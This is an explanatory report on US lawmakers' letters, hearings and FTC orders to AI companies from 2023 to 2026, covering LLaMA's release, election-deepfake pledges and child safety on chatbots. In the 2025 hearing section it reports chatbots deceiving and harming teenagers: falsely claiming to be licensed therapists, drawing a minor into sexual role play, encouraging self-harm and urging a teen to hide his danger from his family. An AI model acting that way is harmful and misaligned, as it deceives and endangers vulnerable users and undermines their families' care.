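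Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on 6 June, three weeks after questioning Altman. Writing as chair and ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), they conceded that open models have considerable benefits. Outsiders can examine such models to find and fix flaws, and can do research that closed systems like GPT-4 don't readily allow. The senators also wrote that innovation and competition may suffer if only a few companies hold the expertise.

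The senators objected to open release mainly because nobody can undo it. The developer of a closed model can correct it or cut off an abusive customer, but Meta cannot take LLaMA back from a fraudster who has a copy. The senators wrote that, at least for now, companies could control centralised models better than open ones. In their example, ChatGPT refused to write a note "pretending to be someone's son asking for money", while LLaMA wrote it.

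Some of their evidence was weaker than it looked. ChatGPT was a finished product that OpenAI had trained to refuse such requests, while LLaMA was closer to a raw component, though Meta had chosen to release it that way. The senators also wrote that pornographic deepfakes feature women 96 percent of the time, but according to the headline of the article they cited, 96 percent is the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic.

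The charge about Meta's own conduct was stronger. Blumenthal and Hawley argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread, appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment, and had published far less about its testing than OpenAI had about GPT-4. Internal documents could prove or disprove these claims, and the senators in effect asked for them in nine questions due on 15 June, nine days after the letter.

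The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them, what safeguards were meant to stop the model spreading, and whom Meta had consulted inside and outside the company. They asked for any takedown notices Meta had sent since the leak, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own computers instead of giving them the weights. They also asked about the use of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp data in training, and whether Meta had a policy on when a model is too capable to publish. Most of the questions called for specific answers, and nine days was a short time to prepare them, since the first question alone had five parts.

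### The complaint about intimidation

People who built or defended open models took the letter as a threat. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute think tank, called it a "nasty gram" in an interview with the technology site VentureBeat. He argued that senators who send such letters imply an "or else" without saying they will regulate the company. He expected lawmakers to put similar pressure on other firms that host or do business with open projects, and in this way regulate open-source AI without passing a law.

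William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, said it almost felt as if OpenAI and Congress were working together. Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley, thought Microsoft was acting through OpenAI against a competitor, as it had once attacked the free operating system Linux. Neither offered evidence in the interview, and the senators' remarks about entrenched incumbents suggest otherwise.

The better objections were about risk. Vipul Ved Prakash had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, and his company, Together, ran a project to copy LLaMA's training data. He said spammers would not bother with language models because they had much cheaper ways to write spam. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, accepted that people could misuse LLaMA but said it was much smaller than the leading closed models. A laboratory backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates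 had also just released Falcon, an open model that he and William Falcon considered better than LLaMA. Manning concluded that withholding LLaMA would have made little difference, and that governments should often regulate uses of AI instead of access to it. IBM's witness had made much the same argument to the senators in May.

Prakash and Falcon both ran companies that depended on open software, so they had an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't make their arguments wrong. The complaint about intimidation is harder to accept in Meta's case. As a subcommittee chair, Blumenthal could not issue a subpoena, and Meta has plenty of lawyers. A volunteer group that received the same letter might well have stopped publishing models, and outsiders would probably never have learned why.

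### What Meta did next

Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but at a company meeting that week he reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach". It is unclear whether Meta sent the senators anything privately, so its response to their nine questions can't be assessed.

About a week after Blumenthal and Hawley's letter, VentureBeat relayed a report that Meta was preparing a new version of LLaMA for commercial use. On 18 July, six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2, free for research and for most businesses. The senators had asked whether the leak had led Meta to change its policy on sharing models. With Llama 2, Meta changed that policy to allow much wider release.

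Meta also did some things the senators had asked about. It trained versions of Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests, published a much longer account of its safety tests, and attached a licence that listed forbidden uses. The letter probably does not explain the safety training, because six weeks is very little time to plan and carry out such training on a large model, and a company that wants businesses to use its model needs that model to be safe. The letter may have affected what Meta chose to publish, but there is no evidence that it did.

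In a letter to Senator Warner on 11 June 2024, Meta (2024) wrote that the licence terms for Llama 2 and Llama 3 "strictly prohibit" many malicious uses, including deliberate deception. It said the terms also let it audit how people use the models and act against licensees who break the rules or refuse an audit. This is the closest public answer to Blumenthal and Hawley's question about tracking misuse. But Meta did not say whether it had ever audited anyone, and it can enforce a licence only against people it can identify. Whoever posted the first LLaMA on BitTorrent ignored its licence.

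### Warner's letters of 2023

Warner had already written to the heads of ten companies on 26 April 2023, three weeks before Altman's first hearing. His office's *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Prioritize Security and Prevent Malicious Misuse* (2023) lists them as Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Midjourney, OpenAI, Percipient.ai, Scale AI and Stability AI. He gave them a month to answer sixteen questions about security.

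Many of Warner's sixteen questions invited promotional answers, such as those asking for an overview of each company's security strategy, how it kept up with best practice, and whether it helped to develop technical standards. Two could have drawn more specific answers, because they asked how each company had handled past security incidents and how it prevented unauthorised access to its models. Meta received these questions less than two months after LLaMA leaked, so an honest answer would have had to discuss the leak.

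In August Warner wrote to more firms on narrower subjects, including Google's testing of AI in real medical settings. On 10 August he wrote to OpenAI, Google and Snap after a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that their chatbots gave advice that encouraged eating disorders, according to his office's *Warner Presses AI Companies to Stop Promoting Eating Disorders* (2023).

The letters of 16 August concerned the voluntary commitments that seven companies had made to the White House in July. *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Ramp Up Safety & Security Measures* (2023), the press release from Warner's office, lists thirteen recipients in two groups.

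- Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made the commitments. Warner asked them to extend their promises to less capable models, and to add promises about how they would prevent the worst misuse by consumers.
- Apple, Databricks, Midjourney, Mistral AI, Scale AI and Stability AI had not. He asked them what they planned to do about security and transparency.

He also wanted all of them to guard against abuses including nonconsensual sexual images, real-time facial recognition, and help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. The request about less capable models was a good one, because a model well behind the leaders can still do harm once anyone can download it.

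Scale AI and Stability AI joined the White House commitments that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Warner may have added some pressure, but the White House was recruiting companies itself, and several he had not written to, including Nvidia and Salesforce, signed in the September round. In his August release, Warner mentioned the April letters but did not say whether anyone had answered them.

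### How many firms did he ask in 2024?

On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, a group of technology companies signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections. They promised, among other things, to develop ways of marking AI-generated media, to look for deceptive election content and to tell the public what they were doing. Warner, who had praised the accord, sent the signatories nine questions on 14 May about what they had done to carry it out and asked for answers within ten days.

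The sources disagree about how many companies Warner asked and how many replied. *Major tech companies pledge efforts to monitor AI-based content* (2024), in Washington Technology, counts 19 replies from 24 companies. *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024), the May release from Warner's office, lists 26 companies. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, counts 27 signatories, 85 percent of which gave Warner some information.

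Of these numbers, 26 is correct. The extra signatory, the advertising technology firm Zefr, is missing from Warner's list, and the Brennan Center's company-by-company ratings mark his letter as not applicable to it. The figure of 24 leaves out GitHub and LinkedIn, which belong to Microsoft. Warner listed them separately, and according to *Sen. Warner Sends Letter to Munich Tech Accord Signees* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, he wrote to LinkedIn's chief executive as well as Microsoft's. Microsoft's reply covered all three companies.

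The number of replies changed because one arrived late. When Warner published them on 7 August, MeriTalk (2024), a news site on government technology, listed 19 firms. ElevenLabs then sent a reply dated 8 August, and *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024), from Warner's office, now lists 20. Those 20 letters covered 22 of the 26 companies, which gives the Brennan Center's figure of 85 percent. Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota did not respond.

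Truepic, Anthropic, Snap and TikTok met the deadline. OpenAI missed it by five days, Meta by eighteen days and ElevenLabs by eleven weeks. ElevenLabs makes voice-cloning software, the kind of tool somebody had used that January to imitate President Biden in robocalls to New Hampshire voters.

### Grading OpenAI and Meta

Anna Makanju, vice-president of global affairs, replied for OpenAI. Makanju (2024) did not follow Warner's numbering, as Meta did, so a reader has to match her paragraphs to his questions. Three of the questions were for social media platforms, which OpenAI did not run at the time.

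| Question | OpenAI, 29 May 2024 | Meta, 11 June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How do you mark AI-made media, and must firms that build on your product do so? | Restatement: metadata on images, planned for video; nothing on other firms | Restatement: labels, watermarks, metadata; a licence against deception, but no duty to mark media |
| 2. What public education have you run, and how many people engaged with it? | Restatement: a fund for AI education; no engagement figures | Restatement: voting information, fact-checkers; no engagement figures |
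| 3. What resources have you given news media and civil society? | Restatement: the same fund; a detection tool for testers | Restatement: training for European fact-checkers |
| 4. How have you worked with candidates and election officials? | New information, though slight: meetings in Europe, India, South Korea and Mexico; nothing on candidates | Restatement: extra account security, voting alerts |
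| 5. Have you developed detection tools that others can use? | Restatement: an image detector, with no accuracy figure | Restatement: an admission that no method catches everything |
| 6. What detection methods is your platform developing? | Not applicable | Restatement: a pointer to answer 1, which describes no classifier |
| 7. How can victims of impersonation report it on your platform? | Not applicable | Restatement: general reporting tools; unclear on separate ones for public figures |
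| 8. How can they report it if someone used your AI model? | Restatement: a way to report custom chatbots; nothing for victims | Restatement: a pointer to answer 7, although the relevant channels are in answer 1 |
| 9. Do platforms share information, and will you join a common database? | Not applicable | Restatement; no answer on the database |

OpenAI had announced nearly everything in its letter in posts on its website in January and on 7 May 2024. Makanju told Warner that the image detector had shown "high accuracy" but omitted the figure OpenAI had published three weeks earlier, that the detector correctly identified about 98 percent of images made by OpenAI's own generator, DALL·E 3. Makanju did disclose the tool's main weakness, which was trouble telling DALL·E 3's images from those of other companies' models.

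Meta's letter is easy to assess because it links to the blog posts, licences and reports it summarises. The company opened by saying that about 40,000 people worked on safety and security, and that it had invested more than $20 billion in the area since 2016. Warner had not asked for either figure, and Meta did not answer his question about how many people engaged with its public education work.

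OpenAI disclosed more when senators questioned it alone. Two months after Makanju's letter, it answered twelve questions from five senators, and five of those answers contained something new, compared with one of six in Makanju's letter. The subject may account for some of the difference, since OpenAI had more to explain about its contracts and computing pledge than about election images. But Warner's questions also had to suit a chip designer, an antivirus company and a social network, so he could not ask about a particular company's product or decision.

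His 26 letters made it possible to compare companies' answers. TikTok reported that 37 million creators had used its tool for labelling AI content, and Google reported spending €25 million on media literacy and fact-checking. The security firm Trend Micro said it had created no resources for news media or civil society. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform", which is obviously empty when compared with Google's answer.

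Warner thanked the companies but criticised a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in how they enforced their policies. He said that few offered victims of impersonation a clear way to report it, and that the industry had no robust, standard way of sharing information about deceptive content. The table supports his criticism of OpenAI and Meta.

### The Brennan Center's use of the replies

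In February 2025, a year after the accord, the Brennan Center used the replies to check whether companies had kept their promises. It had three sets of evidence.

- The letters to Warner.
- Progress reports that companies could submit for the accord's own website in September 2024.
- Answers to the Brennan Center's own request, which it sent to all 27 signatories in December 2024. Twelve responded.

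For each set, researchers rated every company on each of the accord's eight commitments as met, partly met, or not met/not reported. They skipped commitments that did not apply to a firm, so they did not mark down the chip designer Arm for having no content policy. A company's overall rating on each commitment was its best across the three sets.

Warner's letters drew by far the most responses; fewer than half of the companies took part in either of the other two rounds. Without his letters, the Brennan Center would have had only one e-mail to rate for Amazon and nothing for X, IBM, Intuit or Snap. The companies that replied to Warner addressed an average of 75 percent of their commitments, compared with 66.4 percent across all three rounds.

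The Brennan Center based its ratings entirely on companies' own claims, which it accepted as reported. It said it often could not check them because the accord provided for no outside audit or common measures of progress. Taking the best of three ratings also favours companies that write often. Only Google and OpenAI got full marks on all eight commitments. OpenAI's letter to Warner had earned full marks on only five, and the company earned the other three later, mostly through its December e-mail to the Brennan Center.

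The Brennan Center could therefore rate a paragraph from OpenAI "met" even though the table above labels it a "restatement". The Brennan Center assessed whether the company reported doing what it had promised, regardless of whether the information was new.

Warner's nine questions also left out the accord's second commitment, which was to assess AI models for the risk that people would use them to deceive voters. When companies do this before release, it is a form of pre-deployment testing, and it was probably the commitment that mattered most for a developer. The Brennan Center rated 17 companies on this commitment from their replies to Warner. Ten had reported nothing, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and only Anthropic, ElevenLabs and Google got full marks. Warner's office said that many companies had mentioned testing before release, so some volunteered the information. But because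 Warner hadn't asked, the silence of the others is weaker evidence that they did no such testing.

### What lasted until 2026

Meta's reply shows that a company commits itself to little by describing its current practice. Meta told Warner that it had built "the largest independent fact-checking network of any platform", and relied on the network in two of its nine answers. In January 2025, two months after the election, it announced the end of the programme in the United States. A letter to Zuckerberg of 17 August 2026, published by Rep. Kevin Mullin's office (2026), complained that Meta had withdrawn the safeguard from American users before a major election while reportedly keeping it in other countries. Meta had broken no promise to Warner, because it had told him only what it was doing in June 2024, and he had not asked how long it would continue.

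The accord had a similar limit, since its title referred only to the 2024 elections. In June 2026, Verified Voting (2026), an election security group, was among those still asking companies to commit to it for future elections.

Warner tried again on 16 March 2026, when his party was in the minority and he was the Intelligence Committee's vice-chairman. According to his office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026), he wrote to 17 companies ahead of the midterm elections, the week after the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released AI-generated videos of a sitting senator and a candidate. He set out measures he wanted the companies to adopt and said he would welcome a public commitment to them, but this time he asked no questions.

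Several of the measures return to points that OpenAI and Meta had left open in 2024:

- AI developers should write licence terms that oblige firms reselling their tools to mark AI-made media (question 1).
- They should give victims of impersonation a clear way to report it, and keep staff to look for such campaigns (question 8).
- Social media platforms should share information about manipulated content and keep a public database of what they remove (question 9).

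This list was more precise than the one in 2024, and Warner had evidently learned from the replies. But Warner (2026) set no deadline and made suggestions rather than asking questions. A company can be publicly named for ignoring a published question, but one that doesn't adopt a suggestion hasn't failed to reply to anything. Nine days later he returned to asking questions when he and five colleagues wrote to six AI companies about their work for the Department of Defense, as his office reported in *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies' Engagements* (2026).

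### Who got the letters

The letter about LLaMA and Warner's mailings of 2023 and 2024 add up to 54 letters to 32 firms.

| Letters received | Firms |
|---|---|
| 5 | Google |
| 4 | Meta, OpenAI |
| 3 | Anthropic, Microsoft, Stability AI |
| 2 | Amazon, Apple, Inflection, Midjourney, Scale AI, Snap |
| 1 | Adobe, Arm, Databricks, ElevenLabs, Gen, GitHub, IBM, Intuit, LG, LinkedIn, McAfee, Mistral AI, NetApp, Nota, Percipient.ai, TikTok, Trend Micro, True Media, Truepic, X |

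Six firms received 22 of the 54 letters, about two in five. This share understates the concentration. Warner wrote to 17 of the 20 firms in the bottom row only because they had signed the Munich accord, and without that mailing, the six received 16 of 28 letters. If GitHub and LinkedIn count as part of Microsoft, Microsoft ties with Google for the most letters. The table omits the three letters that lawmakers sent to OpenAI alone in the summer of 2024. Including them would put OpenAI first with seven.

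The pattern continued in 2026. Warner's March list included Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft. In May, two House members, Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer, questioned the same five companies and two others about the midterms, according to Lawler's office (*Lawler, Gottheimer Press for Accountability From AI Companies Ahead of 2026 Elections*, 2026).

Senators have good reasons to write to the best-known developers. These companies have the most users and usually the most capable models, and they have American offices and reputations to protect. OpenAI, for example, is the right company to ask about how ChatGPT handles voting information.

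Writing to the best-known companies is a worse approach to tools that anyone can download, or to deception, where a small company's image or voice generator may be just as useful as a famous one. Senators wrote to Meta, whose LLaMA leak had been in the news. They did not write to the laboratory in the Emirates that released Falcon, a model at least as good as LLaMA, though Congress has little hold over that laboratory anyway. They also did not write to any of the American groups that published smaller open models.

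Companies also received letters because they had made promises. In May 2024, Warner asked companies that had signed the Munich accord how they were protecting that year's elections. They included Arm, which designs processors, and NetApp, which sells data storage. He did not ask Midjourney, one of the most popular image generators, because it had not signed. He had written to Midjourney twice in 2023, and he added it to his list in 2026.

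## Inquiries into chatbots and children in 2025

In 2025 senators turned from election deepfakes to chatbots that children treat as friends or therapists. A companion chatbot plays a character and maintains a relationship with the user. The best known was Character.AI, where users can create their own characters, but young people also confided in general assistants such as ChatGPT. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice that year, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight*.

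OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI all restricted what teenagers could do with their chatbots while senators were questioning the companies. These restrictions seem to be the best evidence from 2023–2025 that Congress can change a company's conduct by asking, but the senators' influence is hard to judge because bereaved families, reporters, state attorneys general and a federal regulator were pressing the same companies in the same months.

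### Letters in the spring

On 2 April 2025 two Democratic senators, Alex Padilla and Peter Welch, wrote to the makers of Character.AI, Chai and Replika. In the letter to Chai, they mentioned the suicide of a 14-year-old boy and asked how the company was protecting minors' mental health (U.S. Senate, 2025). They also asked how the companies trained their models (CNN, 2025). Several families had sued Character.AI months before the senators wrote.

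Character.AI told CNN that it took the concerns "very seriously" and was in contact with both senators' offices. Chai and Luka, which makes Replika, did not comment to CNN, according to Futurism. None of the three companies publicly answered any of the senators' questions.

The same month, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta about a *Wall Street Journal* report that its chatbots held sexually explicit conversations with minors. At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing that September, recorded in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), Blackburn complained that they had received no reply "worth anything". She quoted an unnamed Meta spokesman who had called the reported use of the chatbots "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Less than four months after the senators' letter, Reuters obtained Meta's own rules for its chatbots.

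### Meta's internal rules

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", allowed chatbots to have "romantic" and "sensual" exchanges with children. Josh Hawley now chaired the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, and he opened an investigation the next day. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, gave Mark Zuckerberg until 19 September to produce five groups of documents:

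1. Every draft and final version of the standards.
2. The products they covered, and the controls meant to stop romantic exchanges with users under 18.
3. Safety reviews and incident reports that mentioned minors.
4. Drafts of what Meta had told users, Congress and regulators about the safety of minors.
5. Documents showing who had decided to change the standards, when and why.

He also told Meta to preserve its records, including messages on personal devices that staff used for work.

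Hawley's request was better than most that senators sent between 2023 and 2025. He knew the title of the document he wanted, so Meta could not satisfy him with a summary of its policies. Earlier drafts would show whether anyone had objected to the rules, and the fourth group of documents would let investigators compare Meta's public assurances with what its staff knew.

Meta said publicly that its policies prohibited sexualised content about children and sexual role play between adults and minors, according to NDTV's *Meta Faces Probe Over AI Chatbot's "Romantic" Talk With Children*. This statement did not clearly cover the case Reuters had described, in which a child talks to a chatbot with no adult involved.

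Hawley acknowledged in his letter that Meta had already retracted the passages, though only after they came to light. On 19 August a bipartisan group of senators also wrote to Meta, saying it was unclear what the revisions contained and whether they covered violent or false content for children (U.S. Senate, 2025).

### The hearing of 16 September 2025

Hawley's subcommittee heard five witnesses under oath in under two hours. Three were parents.

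Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Florida, spoke about her son Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in 2024 at age 14. He had spent his last months talking to chatbots on Character.AI. She said the chatbots drew him into sexual role play and falsely claimed to be licensed psychotherapists, and that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him to get help from a person. Her lawyers have read his last messages, but she has not, because the company claims they are confidential trade secrets.

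A mother from East Texas testified as Jane Doe. Her autistic son downloaded Character.AI when the app store rated it suitable for ages 12 and up. She and her husband had limited his screen time and used parental controls. She told the senators that he withdrew from his family, stopped eating and began to harm himself, and that chatbots had encouraged this and turned him against his parents. He was living in a residential treatment centre by the time of the hearing. Character.AI pushed her claim into private arbitration and argued that terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15 capped its liability at $100.

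Matthew Raine's son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which his parents had thought was a study tool. Raine testified that the chatbot discouraged Adam from letting his family see the danger he was in, and that it mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. It sometimes referred him to a crisis line and then continued the conversation. In written answers to senators that October, Raine added that he and his wife believed OpenAI's systems had flagged the chats internally, but that nobody had contacted them.

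Adam was using GPT-4o, whose safety tests OpenAI had compressed into a week, and Raine blamed that decision for his son's death. He may be right, but longer testing would have helped only if it had included months-long conversations with a distressed teenager.

The parents had read the chat logs, which made them unusually good witnesses to what the chatbots wrote, but they could not say what the companies had known or decided. Whether a chatbot caused a death was a question for the courts, where the parents' cases were still pending.

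Robbie Torney, of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, presented evidence about how common such failures were. The group's polling found that three in four teenagers had used AI companions, while only 37 percent of parents knew their children were using AI. The group and Stanford Medicine had also tested Meta's chatbot using accounts registered to 14-year-olds. Even when testers made obvious references to suicide, only about one in five conversations led to appropriate help. Torney said that when the group shared these results with Meta, he heard only from the company's crisis communications staff.

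Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association told the senators that relationships in adolescence predict health decades later, and that time with a chatbot displaces those relationships. He conceded that nobody yet had long-term evidence on AI.

No AI company testified. Senator Josh Hawley said he had invited company representatives, but the only company he named was Meta, which he had asked to send Zuckerberg or a substitute. Zuckerberg declined, according to *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), from Hawley's office. Blackburn read out her office phone number for any company that wanted to give its side, and said that if Meta's leaders were too frightened to call, "maybe we'll subpoena you".

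She had more reason to say so than senators usually do, because the full committee's chair, Chuck Grassley, could issue a subpoena if its ranking member, Dick Durbin, agreed. Durbin, who was also the ranking member of Hawley's subcommittee, sat beside Hawley that afternoon and said they were working on this together.

### What Hawley asked for, and what he got

Two days later Hawley sent document requests to Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, due on 17 October. *Hawley Letter to Meta* (Hawley, 2025), the copy addressed to Zuckerberg, has an annex of 14 numbered requests.

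Answers to some of these requests would have included facts that no company had published. Hawley asked for the number of users under 18 on each type of plan and their average hours of use, with the hours between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. counted separately. He also asked how often someone had registered with a birth date that made them under 13 and changed it within an hour to one that made them over 13. A general statement about safety would not answer that question, and a high count would show that a company's age limit was a formality.

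Other requests were too broad to enforce. Hawley demanded every instance in which a chatbot had "failed to block" harmful content, which a company can list only if it detected the failures. His last request was for all documents related to any of the other 13. The annex also has signs of hurried drafting. The question about birth dates refers to users "in the State", a phrase that fits a state investigator's demand but not a senator's.

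There is little public evidence that Hawley obtained anything. The hearing record stayed open for 14 days, long enough to include any documents Meta delivered by its 19 September deadline, but the printed version lists only two people's statements and a survey as Hawley's submissions. Companies may have handed over material privately, since he had offered to discuss confidentiality agreements, but neither request has received a public answer so far.

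### What changed, and when

The table sets the companies' changes beside everything else that was pressing on them. The dates are those of announcements.

| Date | Congress | Rival causes | Company change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | | Garcia and Doe sue Character.AI | |
| 2 April 2025 | Letters to Character.AI, Chai and Luka | | |
| April 2025 | Letter to Meta | *Wall Street Journal* report on Meta's chatbots | |
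| 14 August 2025 | | Reuters reports Meta's rules | Meta has withdrawn the passages on romance with children |
| 15 August 2025 | Hawley opens his inquiry into Meta | | |
| 25 August 2025 | | 44 state attorneys general write to a dozen companies | |
| Late August 2025 | | Raine family sues OpenAI | OpenAI promises better safeguards; Meta says its chatbots will avoid self-harm and romance with teenagers |
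| 10 September 2025 | | Federal Trade Commission issues orders to seven companies | |
| 16 September 2025 | Hearing | Another family sues Character.AI | OpenAI announces age prediction and stricter rules for under-18s |
| 18 September 2025 | Hawley's requests to five companies | | |
| By 2 October 2025 | | | OpenAI's parental controls are in use |
| 13 October 2025 | | California enacts a law on companion chatbots | |
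| 29 October 2025 | | | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |

### Did Congress cause the changes?

Hawley did not cause Meta's first change, because the company had withdrawn the passages before he wrote. Reuters' reporting explains it.

Meta's second change, the limits on what its chatbots would discuss with teenagers, came two weeks after Hawley's letter. The timing is consistent with his letter having prompted the change, and there is no sign that Meta had announced it earlier. But Meta was also under other pressure. The state attorneys general, who can sue under state consumer law, had written only days before, in a letter posted by their national association, NAAG (2025). The new limits also covered suicide and eating disorders, the subjects of Common Sense Media's tests and of reporting by *The Washington Post* that confirmed the results. Hawley's inquiry may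 have contributed, but the press coverage is the more likely cause.

Torney also told the senators that Meta's chatbot had still been giving his researchers dangerous material on self-harm and eating disorders the night before the hearing. His testimony suggests that Meta had not yet acted on the promise it made in August.

On the morning of the hearing, OpenAI made an announcement that at first looks like the clearest success for Congress. In a post on teenagers' safety, freedom and privacy, Altman wrote that the company was building a system to estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT, and would apply stricter rules to anyone who seemed to be under 18. Hawley held up the post and remarked that it had come out "just coincidentally" that morning.

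Altman published it before any witness had spoken, so the testimony can't have prompted it. The prospect of the hearing could have, and very probably determined the date, but the substance came from elsewhere. Raine said that OpenAI had admitted flaws in its systems on the day his family sued, and had asked for 120 days to work on them. California lawmakers were already discussing the case in a letter of 27 August supporting a bill on companion chatbots (California State Senate, 2025). When the federal orders came in September, OpenAI already had plans for linked parent accounts and for routing users in crisis to help, according to the news aggregator Particle News. The Raines' complaint had also asked the court to order age verification and parental controls, which closely match what OpenAI did next.

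OpenAI had already planned the parental controls before the hearing, so they can't be attributed to it. The lawsuit is a better explanation for age prediction than the hearing is. At most, Congress led OpenAI to make an announcement sooner. OpenAI started applying age prediction to ChatGPT accounts in January 2026.

The announcement also raises doubts about an answer Altman gave Durbin in 2023. Durbin had asked whether AI could be safe for children, and Altman pointed to OpenAI's age limits. Two years later, the company was still building a way to tell which of its users were children.

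It is unclear how well the new protections work. In October 2025, Raine told the senators that a *Washington Post* columnist had gotten past the parental controls within minutes. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a late 2026 blog post by Brinsa, describes a test in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. The sample is small, but parents who rely on the warnings would want to know why some never arrived.

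Character.AI made the biggest change. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. This reversed its earlier approach of offering teenagers a separate version with disclaimers. The announcement came after the senators' spring letters, the hearing and Hawley's document deadline. It also came one day after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots, as Garcia and Torney had both urged Congress to do.

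Of the changes companies made in 2025, Congress most plausibly had some influence on Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors. But the company was also defending several families' lawsuits, answering a federal order and facing a new California law. Its announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators, which is consistent with the timing. The comparison with other companies is more informative, because OpenAI and Meta received the same requests from Hawley on the same day and neither barred minors from open-ended chat that autumn. Unlike them, Character.AI sold little except companionship, and it faced the most lawsuits over children's deaths.

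A year later the company ran out of money, and on 12 October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy protection. It blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). In a court application it mentioned potential liabilities from litigation and "regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Its costs were at least as serious a problem. It had spent about $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Unlike the senators who had written to the company, state attorneys general had standing to object to a sale. Dozens of them then told the bankruptcy court that any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and privacy, and reserved the right to object.

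Not everyone thinks the ban was a good result. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification and blanket bans failed on social media and would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards aimed at documented harms. On that view, OpenAI chose the better kind of measure, even if the first version worked poorly. Garcia, by contrast, argued that chatbots in their current form are not safe for children at all.

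### Orders from the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had asked companies similar questions a week before Hawley did. It issued its orders on 10 September 2025, according to PPC Land, and announced them the next day. The FTC listed the recipients as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. All five companies that Hawley wrote to on 18 September had already received an order, either directly or through a parent company.

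The orders rest on section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the commission study an industry without suspecting any particular company of breaking the law. The commissioners voted 3–0 for them. One of them, Melissa Holyoak, cited reports that companies might have ignored warnings from their own employees, as ConsumerAffairs' *FTC probes AI ‘friendship’ chatbots for risks to kids* noted. The commission wanted to know how the companies:

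- make money from the time users spend with chatbots;
- design and approve characters;
- test for harm before and after release, and reduce it for children;
- enforce their age limits;
- use what people tell the chatbots.

Much of this overlaps with Hawley's annex, but unlike his requests, the FTC's orders are compulsory. The FTC gave the companies 45 days to answer. If a company ignores an order, the government can ask a court to enforce it, and the company can owe a penalty for every day it is late. Lying is also riskier in an answer to the FTC, because the false-statements law clearly covers answers to a federal agency but may not cover a reply to one senator.

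A senator has some advantages over the FTC. Hawley could publish a company's answer the day it arrived, name the company and ask a sharper question the following week. The FTC is not allowed to publish trade secrets or confidential business information, so its report will probably combine much of what individual companies said. Its process also leaves room for delay, since it invited the companies to discuss the timing and format of their answers by 25 September, according to Particle News.

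The orders came too late to explain the changes that Meta and OpenAI announced in August, and OpenAI had promised its parental controls before it received its order. The orders more plausibly influenced Character.AI, which ended open-ended chats for minors at about the time its answers were due.

By the summer of 2026 the public had learned almost nothing from the FTC's study. In June, about eight months after the original deadline, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the companies were cooperating and that data was already arriving. He expected to publish a report "sometime next year" (2027), which would still be quick for the FTC, since he said such studies usually take about five years. He had kept the number of companies small so that the report would not be out of date when it was published.

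Ferguson also said he wanted to understand the market before bringing enforcement cases. By then families had already filed at least 20 wrongful-death cases against AI companies, Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI and Altman, and at least seven states had passed laws on how chatbots deal with minors. In September 2026 the FTC opened a separate, broader investigation into the safety of AI systems, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

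Senators had also begun writing to the FTC as well as to the companies. That October, Schiff and Padilla (2025) told FTC Chairman Ferguson that children could easily get around the chatbots' safety measures, and urged the commission to make sure that companies' safeguards work reliably for children. In March 2026, a group of senators backed the study in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) and raised the problem of toys with built-in chatbots, which Prinstein had described at the hearing.

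The FTC Act allows the commission to give confidential material to a committee or subcommittee of Congress, provided it notifies the company that supplied it. Individual senators don't have this access. As a subcommittee chair, Hawley could ask the FTC for whatever the five companies had filed in response to its orders, even if none of them answered him.

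## What happens when a company does not answer

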